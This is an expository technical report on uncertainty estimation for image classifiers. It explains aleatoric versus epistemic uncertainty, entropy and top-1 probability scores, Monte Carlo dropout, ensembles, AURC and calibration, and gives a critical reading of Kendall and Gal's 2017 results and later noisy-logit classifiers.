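# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in vision models, and whether entropy or top-1 probability better flags a classifier's errors

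## Uncertainty scores for image classifiers and how they are judged

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten numerals for a handwritten digit, or "cat" and "dog" for a photograph. Modern classifiers are neural networks, and they return an answer for every image, including images too blurred to read and images of things that are not on the list. Uncertainty estimation gives each answer a score, so that a person or another program can tell which answers need checking. The two simplest scores are the probability of the top class and the entropy of all the class probabilities, both taken straight from the network's output. More ambitious methods try to split the uncertainty into a part that comes from the image and a part that comes from gaps in what the model has learned.

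### From an image to class probabilities

A network passes pixel values through many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, with weights that training has fitted to labelled examples. The last layer produces one real number per class, called a logit. Logits can take any value, so a final step, the softmax function, converts them into probabilities. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ the probability of class $k$ is

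$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}.$$

Suppose a network with the classes cat, dog and fox produces the logits 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, which sum to 10, so the class probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and the prediction is "cat".

The top-1 probability is the largest of these numbers, here 0.70, and a low value signals uncertainty. Papers also call it maximum softmax probability, maximum softmax response, maximum class probability or softmax response.

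Predictive entropy uses the whole list:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k.$$

For the cat image this gives 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. Entropy ranges from zero, when one class has all the probability, to $\ln K$ (1.10 for three classes), when all $K$ classes are equally probable.

With two classes, both scores always rank images in the same order of uncertainty, because entropy falls whenever the top-1 probability rises. With three or more classes, they can disagree. Suppose a second image has probabilities 0.55, 0.44 and 0.01. Its top-1 probability is lower than the cat image's, so it is more uncertain by that score. But its entropy is only 0.74, because nearly all the probability is on two classes, so the cat image is more uncertain by entropy. This report also examines whether such disagreements matter in practice and which score is the better guide when they occur.

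The softmax formula does not guarantee that a prediction with probability 0.70 has a 70% chance of being right. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that small additions to the logits change the output a lot because the exponential grows so fast. Adding 1 to the cat logit above raises the probability of cat from 0.70 to 0.86.

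### Two sources of doubt

Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin *alea* (a die), comes from the data. For example, a smudged digit could be a 1 or a 7, and a reader who had studied a million more digits still could not tell which the writer meant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, as when the cat, dog and fox network is shown a sharp photograph of a badger. Any naturalist could name the animal, but the network's training included no badgers. Training it on labelled badgers, with a class added for them, would remove this uncertainty.

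Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the same contrast with two guesses. A person guessing how a coin will land and a person with no Swahili guessing whether "kichwa" means head or tail may both answer "fifty-fifty", but only the second can look up the answer.

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" predate neural networks. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, trace them to Ian Hacking's 1975 account of how thinkers from Pascal to Laplace understood probability, either as the stable frequency of an event (aleatoric) or as a degree of belief (epistemic). Risk engineers later applied the distinction to their own models. *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* describes how analysts of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a US nuclear-waste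 repository, separated the disruptions that might occur at the site over 10,000 years from their own uncertainty about many of the model's inputs.

Engineers also found that the split between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. In the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel reviewing guidance on earthquake hazard compared two ways of modelling the same region. An analyst who treats earthquakes as random events scattered over an area has far less epistemic uncertainty than one who models individual faults of unknown position and extent, though the total uncertainty hardly differs. The panel added that a coin's uncertainty is aleatory before the flip and epistemic once the coin has landed unseen, yet a rational bettor should offer the same odds at both moments. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, gave the pragmatic rule that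 uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, observe that engineering calculations still often mix the two. Their example is wind on a building, which is random but whose statistics engineers know only from a finite record.

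Machine-learning researchers took over the terms in the 2010s, among them Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, who proposed a way for one vision network to estimate both. The meaning narrowed on the way. For the engineers, Gruber and colleagues note, missing knowledge could include expert judgement, unmeasured variables and the right form of model. Deep-learning work usually assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent the truth, which leaves only the question of whether training has found the right weights. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares the usage of physicists with that of machine-learning researchers, likewise finds that "epistemic" in machine learning usually refers to uncertainty in a model's parameters after training, which a larger training set would reduce. (Some authors write "statistical"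 for aleatoric and "systematic" for epistemic.)

Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a fixed image. It remains however many training images of the same kind the model has seen, but a sharper photograph of the smudged digit would remove it. Similarly, Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two overlapping classes becoming separable when the learner receives a second measurement.

### Several predictions for one image

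A single list of class probabilities cannot distinguish the smudged digit from the badger, since a network could return an even split for either. The network could also assign the badger to one class with near certainty. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) show why with a two-class sketch in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. A function fitted to the training data keeps rising beyond the range of that data, and softmax turns the large extrapolated value into a probability of nearly 1, although the training data don't justify that confidence.

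Bayesian methods start from the idea that many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well. Models with these different weights should make similar predictions on inputs close to the training data, but may disagree on inputs far from it. Computing the full range of plausible weights is intractable for a deep network, so practitioners sample a few models using methods that require less computation.

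Gal and Ghahramani's method, Monte Carlo dropout, estimates model uncertainty by leaving dropout on after training. Dropout sets a random selection of a network's units to zero at each training step, which discourages overfitting, and engineers normally switch it off once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout, the user runs the same image through the network many times, with a new random selection of units disabled in each pass. The average of the outputs serves as the prediction, and their spread as a sign of model uncertainty. The method needs no second network and no retraining if the original used dropout.

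A deep ensemble averages the class probabilities of several separately trained networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) uses five networks by default, each trained on the full dataset. The networks differ because each starts from different random weights and is trained on the examples in a different order. Training five networks takes five times as much compute as training one.

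A two-class example shows what the extra predictions add. Suppose five networks each give the smudged digit a probability of about 0.5 for "1" and 0.5 for "7". Suppose five others, which distinguish only cats from dogs, give the badger cat-probabilities of 0.95, 0.10, 0.90, 0.05 and 0.50. For both images, the average is 0.5 for each class, so the top-1 probability of the average is the same. The predictive entropy is also the same, because for several models it is the entropy of their averaged probabilities. The scores differ only when they take into account disagreement among the networks, and mutual information is the usual measure of that disagreement. The five outputs for an image act as samples from a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities for that image.

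Researchers disagree about how faithful those samples are, especially for dropout. Gal and Ghahramani derived their method as an approximation to Bayesian inference in a statistical model called the deep Gaussian process. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found it more plausible to regard dropout as an ensemble of networks that share weights, at least when the dropout rate hasn't been tuned to the training data. They reasoned that a sensible approximation to a Bayesian posterior has to depend on the data. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) lists further objections, including the method's sensitivity to dropout settings.

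### What a score is for

Uncertainty estimates can be judged in at least four ways. In error detection, the score should rank a classifier's wrong predictions as more uncertain than its right ones. In selective classification, the classifier uses that ranking to decide when to abstain, for instance by passing its least certain cases to a person. In out-of-distribution detection, the score should identify inputs that come from a different source than the training data. In calibration, the stated probabilities should match how often the predictions are correct.

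Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors are goals that only partly overlap. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, imagine a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. An ape of a breed missing from the training set is unfamiliar, but the answer "ape" may well be right. A meerkat is also unfamiliar, and any answer is wrong. An ordinary bear that the network mistakes for an ape is a familiar input with a wrong answer. A detector of unfamiliar inputs should flag the ape and the meerkat, while a detector of errors should flag the meerkat and the bear. Jaeger and colleagues describe separate research communities around these tasks, each with its own metrics and baselines, though all cite the same aim of catching a classifier's failures.

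Abstention has the longest history, and *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces the idea of a reject option to work by Chow in 1957. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) brought this idea to deep networks. In its version, the classifier answers when a confidence score reaches a threshold and otherwise returns "don't know". The user sets a desired error rate, and an algorithm uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps errors within that rate with high probability. Coverage is the share of inputs the classifier answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) formally defines two versions of the problem. A user can cap the risk and seek the highest coverage, or fix a minimum coverage and seek the lowest risk.

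### Measuring how well a score ranks errors

Here are six predictions in order of top-1 probability. The last two columns show the results if the classifier answers for that row's image and every image above it, and abstains on the rest.

| Image | Top-1 probability | Correct? | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | yes | 1/6 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 | yes | 2/6 | 0 |
| C | 0.90 | no | 3/6 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
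| D | 0.80 | yes | 4/6 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| E | 0.70 | yes | 5/6 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| F | 0.60 | no | 6/6 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. The two errors, C and F, and the four correct predictions form eight pairs. F has a higher uncertainty score than all four correct predictions, and C has a higher score than A and B, so the error has the higher score in six pairs. AUROC is therefore 6/8 = 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This probability equals the area under the curve that plots the share of errors flagged against the share of correct predictions flagged as the threshold varies, which is where the name comes from.

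The last two columns of the table trace the risk-coverage curve. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed the area under it, AURC, as a way to compare scores, and Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, call it the foremost metric for selective classifiers. On a finite list it is the average selective risk over all the possible cut-offs:

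$$\text{AURC} = \frac{0 + 0 + 0.33 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.33}{6} \approx 0.186.$$

A lower AURC is better. The best possible value for a classifier that gets two of these six wrong is 0.089, which a score would reach by ranking both errors at the bottom. A random order would average 0.333, the error rate. Geifman and colleagues call the gap between the actual and best possible values the excess AURC, which is 0.097 here.

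AUROC and AURC can disagree when the classifier itself changes. Suppose a new training method makes the network get image E wrong too, with a top-1 probability of 0.50. The classifier is now worse, but the new error is easy to spot, so AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.89. AURC worsens from 0.186 to 0.247 because it counts the extra mistake. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC because many uncertainty methods alter the classifier, and under AUROC alone a method can score better by adding obvious errors. This objection to AUROC does not apply when the classifier stays fixed and only the score differs, as when comparing top-1 probability with entropy on one network.

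AUROC also doesn't account for how rare errors are. If only one prediction in a hundred is wrong, a score with a high AUROC may still flag mostly correct predictions. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged predictions that are errors and recall is the share of errors that are flagged.

### Calibration is a separate matter

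AUROC and AURC depend only on the order of the scores, whereas calibration concerns their values. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a classifier as perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions made with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ is correct. For example, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. To measure miscalibration, an evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between them, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

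A score can separate a classifier's errors from its correct answers perfectly and still be poorly calibrated, or be well calibrated and fail to separate them. For example, a classifier might get 60 of 100 images right, each with a top-1 probability of 0.99, and 40 wrong, each at 0.95. Its AUROC is 1 because every error scores lower than every correct answer. But its average confidence is 0.974 and its accuracy is 0.60, so its expected calibration error with ten equal-width bins is 0.374. A second classifier, also right on 60 of 100, gives every image a top-1 probability of 0.60. It is perfectly calibrated on this set, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every image has the same score.

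A well-fitted adjustment that changes scores but keeps their order can improve calibration without affecting error detection. Temperature scaling, the most common method for improving calibration, can change the order. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains that this method rescales all logits by a single number chosen on held-out data. Each image keeps its top class, so accuracy does not change, but with three or more classes, the order of the images' scores can. If the logits of the two images from the start of this section are divided by 5, the top-1 probability of the cat image drops from 0.70 to 0.41 and that of the other image from 0.55 to 0.42, so the cat image becomes the less certain of the two.

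## Kendall and Gal's two kinds of uncertainty

Before 2017, methods for estimating a deep network's uncertainty captured either the aleatoric part or the epistemic part. Kendall and Gal, at the University of Cambridge, put both into one vision network and measured what each contributed. Their paper opens with two failures. In May 2016, a car's driver-assistance system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky, and a person died. A photo-labelling program also tagged two African Americans as gorillas. Kendall and Gal argued that the systems might have avoided both errors if they could have assigned high uncertainty to those outputs.

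Kendall and Gal worked on two tasks that need an answer for every pixel. In depth regression, a network uses a single colour photograph to estimate how far away each visible surface is. In semantic segmentation, it assigns each pixel a class such as road, car or sky. Segmentation is classification repeated at each pixel, so the results bear on classifiers generally, but Kendall and Gal did not test a classifier that gives one label per image.

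### A network that predicts its own noise

An ordinary depth network is trained to minimise the squared difference between predicted and measured depth, which treats every pixel's measurement as equally reliable. Noise of constant size is called homoscedastic, and noise that varies with the input is called heteroscedastic. Kendall and Gal expected heteroscedastic noise in photographs, because a network should be able to estimate depth more confidently in a textured room with strong vanishing lines than on a blank wall. They therefore gave the network a second output for each pixel, the variance of the noise. Regression models that predict noise variance date from the 1990s.

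The loss function follows from one assumption, that the measured depth $y$ has a Gaussian distribution centred on the prediction $f(x)$ with variance $\sigma(x)^2$. The negative logarithm of that density is

$$-\ln p(y \mid x) = \frac{(y - f(x))^2}{2\sigma(x)^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln \sigma(x)^2 + \frac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi.$$

The last term is constant, so training can ignore it. Averaging the rest over the $D$ pixels of an image gives

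$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left[\frac{(y_i - f(x_i))^2}{2\sigma(x_i)^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\sigma(x_i)^2\right].$$

If $\sigma$ is the same everywhere, this reduces to ordinary squared error. If it varies, pixels where the network predicts more noise get less weight. Training adjusts each prediction in proportion to the slope of the loss, which is $(f - y)/\sigma^2$. Suppose the network overestimates the depth by 2 metres at two pixels, one in the middle of a road with $\sigma = 0.5$ and one on the edge of a tree with $\sigma = 4$. The slopes are $2/0.25 = 8$ and $2/16 = 0.125$, so the same error has 64 times less influence at the tree pixel. Kendall and Gal call this learned loss attenuation. It makes training more robust to bad measurements, because a few wrong depths along the edges of trees distort the fit elsewhere less.

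With the first term alone, the model could bring the loss for any error close to zero by predicting a large enough variance. The log-variance term prevents this. For a pixel with an error of 2 metres, the loss changes with the predicted variance as follows.

| Predicted variance | Error term | Log-variance term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.00 | −0.69 | 7.31 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
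| 16 | 0.13 | 1.39 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 2.32 |

Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero shows that the loss is always smallest at $\sigma^2 = (y - f)^2$, here 4. A smaller variance gives the error too much weight in the first term, and a larger one raises the second term by more than it lowers the first. The network learns the variance from the size of its own errors, so the training data doesn't need noise labels. The error at a new pixel is unknown, so the network learns to predict roughly the average squared error at training pixels that look similar.

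That average is an imperfect measure of aleatoric uncertainty because errors along the edges of trees come partly from noisy measurements and partly from poor fitting, and the loss doesn't distinguish the two. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which training with this loss settles on a very poor fit and stays there. Attenuation can cause this because the network learns a high variance where its predictions start out wrong, and the high variance then reduces the slope that would correct them. The paper's remedy is to multiply each point's loss by its predicted variance raised to a power $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the slopes in the road and tree example become 4 and 0.5, so the tree pixel's slope is 8 times smaller than the road pixel's instead of 64.

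Predicting variance is still a common way to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, according to *CUPID* (2026), which adds uncertainty estimates to an existing network. *UnGAP* (2026) uses a predicted log-variance map to weight the training of a network that finds cracks. Its modified loss is meant to keep attenuation from giving difficult examples too little weight.

Kendall and Gal changed the Gaussian loss in two ways. The network outputs $s = \ln \sigma^2$ instead of the variance, which avoids division by zero and lets the output take any value, since $\exp(s)$ is always positive. For their experiments, they also replaced the Gaussian with a Laplace distribution, which penalises the absolute error instead of its square, because they found that this usually works better for regression in vision. *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (Rodríguez-Puigvert,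 Martínez-Cantín and Civera, 2021) gives the Laplace version as $|y - f|/\sigma + \ln\sigma$. It also attenuates noisy pixels, but less steeply than the Gaussian loss.

### Adding the model's own uncertainty

A network trained like this still has only one setting of its weights, and its noise estimate is reliable only where it had data. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2019) shows this with a small network trained on 1,000 points from a noisy sine wave between −3 and 3. Inside that range, the network's predicted mean and variance closely matched the true ones. Outside it, the predictions stayed confident. Averaging over 1,000 sampled settings of the weights instead made the predictions there suitably uncertain.

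For large vision networks, Kendall and Gal used Monte Carlo dropout to get such samples. They made $T$ passes per image, and each pass $t$ returned a depth $\hat{y}_t$ and a variance $\hat{\sigma}_t^2$ for every pixel. The total predictive variance is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) \approx \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t^2 - \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t\right)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{\sigma}_t^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

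The epistemic part is the variance of the predicted depths across passes, which is zero when all passes agree. The aleatoric part is the average of the predicted noise variances. Suppose four passes predict that a wall is 9, 10, 10 and 11 metres away, with noise variances of 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2. The depths have a variance of 0.5 and the noise variances average 1.0, so the total is 1.5, a third of which is epistemic. The same formula works for a deep ensemble, with one term per network instead of one per pass.

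Two of the paper's conference reviewers questioned this construction (NIPS, 2017). One objected to equating epistemic uncertainty with uncertainty about the model. Training a deep network almost never reaches the true minimum of the loss, and the reviewer thought the resulting numerical error might even be the dominant source of error, but neither term represents it explicitly. The other asked whether the depth and the noise should come from two independent networks. Kendall and Gal used a single network whose final part splits into two outputs. This saves computation, but an unfamiliar image that disrupts the shared layers can change both the noise estimate and the depth estimate.

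### Noise on the logits

A classifier has no measured quantity to which a variance could apply, so Kendall and Gal placed the noise one step earlier, on the logits. For each pixel the network outputs a mean logit and a noise level for every class. The method draws $S$ noisy versions of the logits, converts each to probabilities with softmax and averages them. With $c$ as the labelled class, the loss for one pixel is

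$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_s = \mathbf{f}(x) + \boldsymbol{\sigma}(x)\,\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_s, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\ln\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\operatorname{softmax}(\hat{\mathbf{x}}_s)_c\right),$$

where each $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_s$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers that multiply the noise levels class by class. The average has no known exact formula, which is why the method samples. Sampling costs little, because the network itself runs only once and only the final softmax step repeats.

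An example with two classes shows how this weakens the effect of wrong labels. Suppose an annotator has drawn the kerb slightly too far out, so that a pixel of road has the label "pavement", and the network's logit for road is 3 higher than its logit for pavement. Without noise, the probability of pavement is 0.047 and the loss is 3.05. If the network instead predicts a lot of noise, and two draws move the gap between the logits by 4, once in each direction, the probability of pavement is 0.731 in one draw and 0.001 in the other. The average is 0.366, and the loss drops to 1.01. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly the wrong label affects the logits during training, drops from 0.95 to 0.27.

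If the label had been "road", matching the network's best guess, the same noise would have raised the loss from 0.05 to 0.46. Because of this penalty, the classification loss needs no separate log-variance term. Predicting noise lowers the loss only where labels often differ from the network's best guess, as they do along the borders of objects.

Kendall and Gal call these models peculiar because every classifier already has uncertainty that depends on the input. An even split between two classes can express ambiguity without noise on the logits, and Gustafsson and colleagues use the ordinary softmax probabilities as the aleatoric estimate in classification. The extra noise mainly adds loss attenuation during training.

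### Accuracy and speed

Kendall and Gal ran their main experiments on a version of DenseNet with 103 layers and 9.4 million weights. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of earlier layers. They applied dropout after every convolutional layer, disabling each unit 20% of the time, and estimated epistemic uncertainty from 50 passes through the network. They compared four variants of each model: one with the aleatoric loss, one with Monte Carlo dropout, one with both and one with neither.

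Kendall and Gal measure segmentation by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both the predicted and true regions of a class divided by the number in at least one of them, averaged over classes. CamVid has 367 training and 233 test images of streets by day and at dusk, with 11 classes. NYUv2 has 1,449 images of indoor scenes, with 40 classes, and they used an older network, DeepLab-LargeFOV, to segment them. Make3D has 400 training and 134 test photographs with depths from a laser scanner. The table gives IoU (higher is better) for CamVid and NYUv2, and two measures of depth error (lower is better) for Make3D.

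| Model | CamVid IoU | NYUv2 IoU | Make3D relative error | Make3D root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.1 | 36.5 | 0.167 | 3.92 |
| Aleatoric only | 67.4 | 37.1 | 0.149 | 3.93 |
| Epistemic only | 67.2 | 36.7 | 0.162 | 3.87 |
| Both | 67.5 | 37.3 | 0.149 | 4.08 |

The CamVid score of 67.5 set a record in 2017, beating the previous best of 66.9. Kendall and Gal's plain baseline scored 67.1, so modelling uncertainty accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6 points gained. Monte Carlo dropout added 0.1 points, which is less than the 0.2-point difference between two implementations of the same plain network, and the results have no error bars. The aleatoric loss helped more, adding 0.3 points on CamVid and 0.6 on NYUv2 and cutting the relative depth error on Make3D by about a tenth. But the model with both kinds of uncertainty had the worst root-mean-square error of the four, which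 suggests that it was better on typical pixels and worse on a few with very large errors.

Kendall and Gal concluded that aleatoric uncertainty matters more when data are plentiful, because a large training set has already removed most of the epistemic uncertainty. Accuracy gains in models trained on a few hundred images are limited evidence for this. The gains show that attenuation improved accuracy more than averaging over dropout passes did, but they don't measure how much epistemic uncertainty was left.

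Epistemic uncertainty also takes much longer to compute than aleatoric uncertainty. The plain network processed a 640 by 480 image in 150 milliseconds on a graphics card of the time, and the aleatoric output added almost no time. Fifty dropout passes often made it 50 times slower, which would be 7.5 seconds per image. A network with dropout only in its last few layers can avoid most of this delay by running the earlier layers once. DenseNet has dropout throughout, so every pass has to start from the image. Kendall and Gal left real-time epistemic uncertainty to future research, although they had just said that such real-time tools could have averted the two disasters in their introduction.

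### Whether each estimate followed its own source

To test whether the two uncertainty estimates measure different things, which better accuracy would not show, Kendall and Gal trained models on a quarter, half or all of a dataset. They then compared the average uncertainty on test images from that dataset with the average on images from another dataset. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows and rise on images from the other dataset, while aleatoric uncertainty, in their account, should do neither.

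| Training data | Test data | Performance | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make3D, quarter | Make3D | error 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Make3D, half | Make3D | error 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| Make3D, all | Make3D | error 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Make3D, quarter | NYUv2 | – | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| Make3D, all | NYUv2 | – | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| CamVid, quarter | CamVid | IoU 57.2 | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| CamVid, half | CamVid | IoU 62.9 | 0.156 | 1.66 |
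| CamVid, all | CamVid | IoU 67.5 | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| CamVid, quarter | NYUv2 | – | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| CamVid, all | NYUv2 | – | 0.264 | 11.8 |

In the depth rows, both uncertainties are variances. In the segmentation rows, the aleatoric figure is an entropy and the epistemic figure is the variance of the logits in thousandths, so the two columns are not comparable with each other. (Later work mostly uses a different pair for classifiers, expected entropy and mutual information.)

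Epistemic variance largely changes as predicted. With four times the training data, it falls by 64% on Make3D and 31% on CamVid. The network trained on all of CamVid has nearly nine times its usual epistemic variance on images from a different dataset. The rise is smaller for depth, from 2.78 to 4.87, and a network trained on only a quarter of Make3D has a higher variance than that on Make3D itself (7.73). A fixed variance threshold for flagging unfamiliar images would therefore not carry over from one trained network to another.

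Kendall and Gal write that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase for examples unlike the training set, and they repeat this on their conference poster. Their depth results fit the claim, since aleatoric uncertainty stays between 0.485 and 0.521 on Make3D and falls a little on NYUv2. Their segmentation results contradict it. Average aleatoric entropy rises by a factor of 2.4, from 0.111 on CamVid to 0.264 on NYUv2, and the network trained on a quarter of CamVid shows almost the same jump. The figure also varies on CamVid itself, where it is 41% higher for the half-data network than for the full-data network. One of the NIPS reviewers noticed that aleatoric uncertainty fell in one half of the table and roughly doubled in the other, and asked for an explanation. Kendall and Gal kept the claim in the published paper without explaining the difference.

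Two explanations seem possible. NYUv2's rooms may be harder to segment than CamVid's streets, and Kendall and Gal say elsewhere that indoor scenes have much less structure. In that case, some of the increase would reflect real ambiguity in the images. But the CamVid network has only 11 street-scene classes, so it can't label a sofa correctly however clear the photograph is. Entropy that rises for that reason is epistemic uncertainty, even though the table counts it as aleatoric. Separating the two explanations would require the aleatoric entropy of a network trained on NYUv2, as a baseline for how ambiguous those images are, which the table doesn't include. The doubling removes the support that the table was meant to give the estimate, though I don't think it proves that the estimate fails.

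Rodríguez-Puigvert and colleagues found a similar mixture in depth networks trained on computer-generated rooms. In one unfamiliar picture, the epistemic estimate was concentrated on a dog and a door of kinds the network had not seen, and the aleatoric estimate on the edges of objects, largely as the theory predicts. For Van Gogh's painting *Bedroom in Arles*, both estimates were large. These are single images, but the painting shows that the aleatoric estimate, a predicted noise variance, can also rise on unfamiliar input, although it fell in Kendall and Gal's depth results.

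If a model's total variance is right on average, it should roughly equal the model's mean squared error. For the depth network trained on all of Make3D, the aleatoric and epistemic variances add up to 3.27, while the mean squared error is $3.87^2$, or about 15. If the variances are in the same units as the squared error, the network was much too confident. Its epistemic variance is also more than five times its aleatoric variance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the data had explained away most of the epistemic uncertainty.

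### Two estimates, nearly one ranking

Kendall and Gal also tested how well each estimate identifies pixels with wrong predictions, which is closer to what users of uncertainty scores need. They removed the most uncertain pixels in steps and plotted the precision of the rest. Precision rose steadily as they removed more pixels, for both kinds of uncertainty and on both tasks, so both estimates help identify errors.

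The curves for the two kinds were very similar. Kendall and Gal took this to mean that the two estimates rank pixels similarly, and suggested that when a model includes only one kind, that kind tends to make up for the missing one. If the noise output absorbs part of the epistemic uncertainty when nothing else represents it, its value depends on the rest of the model as well as on the image. Similar curves don't prove that the two estimates flag the same pixels, since different rankings can catch equally many errors. But they give no reason to run 50 passes if the only aim is to find mistakes on familiar data.

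Gustafsson and colleagues described the 2017 evaluation as mainly qualitative and set up a harder one. They trained networks on computer-generated street scenes, tested them on real ones, and compared Monte Carlo dropout with deep ensembles while varying the number of passes or networks. The tasks were segmentation and depth completion, in which the network fills in a sparse laser scan using a photograph. Ensembles gave more reliable uncertainty on both. In depth completion, the dropout models became less well calibrated as the number of passes grew, so they would have been better calibrated with their predicted noise alone. Rodríguez-Puigvert and colleagues saw the same thing when they put dropout only in the decoder, the second half of their depth network. Dropout throughout the encoder, the first half, worked nearly as well as an ensemble. The quality of the variance formula's epistemic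 term thus depends a great deal on how one draws the samples.

### Later classifiers with noisy logits

The logit noise stayed relevant longer than the 2017 benchmark results, mostly as a way to train on unreliable labels. Collier, Mustafa and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise*, gave it a firmer basis with a model from econometrics. In this model, each class has a score for a given image, random noise is added to the scores, and the label is the class with the highest result. If the noise is independent, equally large for every class and follows a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve), the softmax formula gives the exact probability of each label. An ordinary classifier therefore assumes noise of a fixed size. Letting the size vary between images and classes makes the classifier heteroscedastic.

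Picking the highest score is an all-or-nothing step, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Collier and colleagues replace it with a softmax whose inputs are divided by a temperature $\tau$. Lowering $\tau$ brings the softmax closer to the all-or-nothing choice but makes the gradients noisier. Kendall and Gal's method is the case with Gaussian noise and $\tau = 1$, though they didn't treat that value as a choice.

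The temperature affected the results. On ImageNet-21k, a collection of 12.8 million images in 21,843 classes, an ordinary classifier and Kendall and Gal's version both reached an average accuracy of 45.9%, while a heteroscedastic classifier with $\tau = 0.15$ reached 46.8%. Tuning the temperature of the ordinary classifier gave 46.3%, so extra tuning accounts for some of the gain but not all of it. Segmentation results were similar. On validation images from Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes, IoU was 74.24 for the ordinary model, 74.22 at $\tau = 1$ and 75.32 at the best temperature. On PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, the corresponding figures were 84.89, 84.55 and 85.89. These segmentation figures are averages over 25 training runs, and they make it less certain that the small gains Kendall and Gal reported from this loss on CamVid and NYUv2 would recur on other datasets.

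In *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification* (2021), Collier, Mustafa and colleagues then dropped the assumption that the noise on different classes is independent. Annotators confuse a dog with a similar breed rather than a random class, or label a photograph "space bar" when someone else would choose "computer keyboard". The method therefore learns which classes have correlated noise in each image. On the standard 1,000-class ImageNet benchmark, top-1 accuracy was 76.7% for ordinary training, 78.7% with independent noise and 79.3% with correlated noise. The best temperature there was 0.9, close to Kendall and Gal's implicit 1, so something near their original method can help a good deal on the right dataset. The pairs with the most strongly correlated noise included "partridge" and "ruffed grouse", and "missile" and "projectile", although nobody had specified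 that these labels overlap.

Most of the gain came from letting the amount of noise vary, and less from the correlations. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) drops the correlations because they don't affect the predicted probabilities under its approximation.

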